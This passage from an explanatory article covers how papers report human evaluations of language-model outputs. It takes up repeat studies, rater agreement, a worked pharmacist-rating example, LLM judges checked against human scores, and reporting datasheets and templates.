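Repeating an experiment tended to give closer results when it had more raters and fewer rating options. Results were also closer on average when people compared texts (16.35) than when they rated each text directly (23.06). These features often occurred together, so the figures don't show which of them helped.

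The 26 experiments probably give too favourable a picture of the field, because their authors had kept the files and agreed to help. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original team did poor work. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can give different results simply because they sample different raters or answers. Sometimes, though, a repeat exposes a weakness in the design. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a study of fluency and also tried a wider range of raters, the same raters at different times, and a new definition of fluency. It concluded that the original had collected too few ratings to compare the systems meaningfully, and that the task may have been ambiguous.

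### How missing details change a reader's conclusion

In the study of scientific definitions described earlier, both raters saw an error in 16% of the best system's definitions, and at least one saw an error in 38%. The paper reports both figures. If it had reported only that 16% contained errors, readers could not have known that the raters disagreed about another 22%. Only 31% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explained how their researchers dealt with disagreements.

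The hospital's results show what readers can miss when a paper leaves out other details. Suppose a paper states only that pharmacists rated two models for accuracy, and that Model A averaged 3.58 and Model B 4.25.

| Missing detail | What a reader may assume | What the full report could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | There are five options and 5 is best, so Model B did well | There are seven options, so 4.25 is barely above the middle, or 1 is best, so Model A won |
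| Training | All the pharmacists applied the same standard | Each had a private rule about missing warnings |
| Agreement | Another panel would give similar scores | The single-rater ICC is 0.33, and scores varied more by rater than by answer |

A low ICC would make the scores less trustworthy, but it would not necessarily change which model scored higher. Ines, Jonas and Karim each gave Model B a higher average than Model A. A paper could show this with a small table of each rater's average for each model.

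### LLM judges tested against human ratings

By Mei and colleagues' count, people judged the outputs in 61% of conference papers on longer texts in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human ratings still rose, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, because research on longer texts grew faster than the share with human ratings fell. Language models sorted the papers for these counts and made some mistakes. People read 356 of the papers the models had selected and rejected 72.

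About half of the hand-read papers also used an LLM judge. At one large conference, the share of papers in which people and LLM judges rated the same criteria was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The drop in 2025 makes the trend unclear, though Mei and colleagues describe it as a rise. These percentages also rely on a language model's labels, which matched those of human coders on this question only 76% of the time.

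A study that tests a judge against human ratings needs to report how reliable those ratings are, because unreliable ratings limit how well any judge can match them:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human scores)

Suppose two papers each report a correlation of 0.50 between a judge and human raters. If the human scores in the first paper have a reliability of 0.30, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.55, so this judge is close to the limit. If the reliability in the second paper is 0.90, the limit is about 0.95, and the judge is mediocre. A reader who doesn't know the reliability can't tell these cases apart. These limits hold only if the judge and the raters don't share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, which could push their correlation higher.

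Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among studies that used human ratings to test automated judges. Other teams can therefore end up scoring thousands of answers with a judge that was tested against badly documented ratings.

Researchers have also begun to use LLM judges to help decide between conflicting human studies. When an original study and its repeat disagreed, the 2025 ReproHum overview used several language models to do the same rating task. For the scientific definitions, the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original study. Belz and colleagues take such a match as a sign that the original is more likely to be right, though they stress that the repeat study's panel may simply have been unusual. The argument is weaker if the models share a bias with the original raters.

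### Datasheets, guidelines and a one-paragraph template

The most detailed remedy is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form on which authors record how they ran a study. It reached version 3.0 in 2024. The hospital would record that it used three raters, a scale from 1 to 5, and direct ratings of each answer, and that accuracy refers to the correctness of an answer's content, judged against an outside reference. ReproHum laboratories complete a datasheet before they repeat a study, then follow that datasheet. Standard entries also let researchers compare many experiments by features such as the number of raters.

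Health researchers have several reporting guidelines for AI, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and CLAIM for medical imaging. In a 2024 review of 142 studies, Tam and colleagues found that none of the guidelines they examined specifically covered human evaluation of language models. Two guidelines for language models followed in 2025: TRIPOD-LLM, for health-care studies in general, and CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both came out after the 142 studies, so the review can't show whether they help.

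Mei and colleagues propose something much shorter, a single paragraph that covers the essentials. The hospital's might read:

Three hospital pharmacists rated the accuracy of eight answers, which two models had given to four patient questions. They chose from five options, each with a written anchor. They first scored five practice answers and discussed their differences. Each then rated the eight answers alone, in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement was 0.33. The team averaged the three scores for each answer and did no power analysis. The appendix contains the guideline, the rating form and all 24 ratings.

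A short summary of a study takes a few minutes to write and answers most of the questions in the table of omissions. To repeat the study, another team would also need the questions given to the models, the models' answers and the rating guideline. A summary can also contain mistakes. For example, Mei and colleagues' sample paragraph about their own study gives a different agreement figure from their methods section.

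All three remedies rely on authors to describe their own work. Mei and colleagues point out that nobody outside the team validates conference checklists and that reviewers rarely audit them. The 2025 ReproHum overview adds that authors still don't release enough information despite such checklists. Honest authors can also make mistakes on a form. The team whose shuffling code failed would have written "random order" on any datasheet, because it believed the code had worked. Others may give answers that are true but too general to follow. Belz and colleagues suggest having an outsider complete the datasheet from the paper and note where they get stuck, but acknowledge that this means more work.

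Language models could make audits cheaper, but GPT-4o-mini, the small and now outdated model that Mei and colleagues tested, wasn't good enough. It matched human coders only 50% of the time on whether a paper included its guideline and 58% of the time on whether the paper described quality procedures. Newer models may do much better, but someone would have to test them against careful human coding first.

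The time it takes to complete long forms is a fair objection to them. Mei and colleagues accept that a team testing a new version of its model every week may reasonably put speed first, but they still want a basic record whenever people do the rating. A team has little reason to complete a full datasheet if it only wants to choose between two drafts of a leaflet, but much more reason if it is publishing a claim about patient safety.

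Publishing the files may be a better use of limited time than filling in a longer form. If a team releases the answers raters saw, the rating form and every rating, readers can recalculate the averages and the agreement, and look for severe raters. They can also catch some mistakes the authors don't know about, such as a wrong total. Files are easiest to share when the paper comes out. Authors who couldn't help Belz and colleagues most often said that they had moved on, usually from a graduate student position, and that the files no longer existed.
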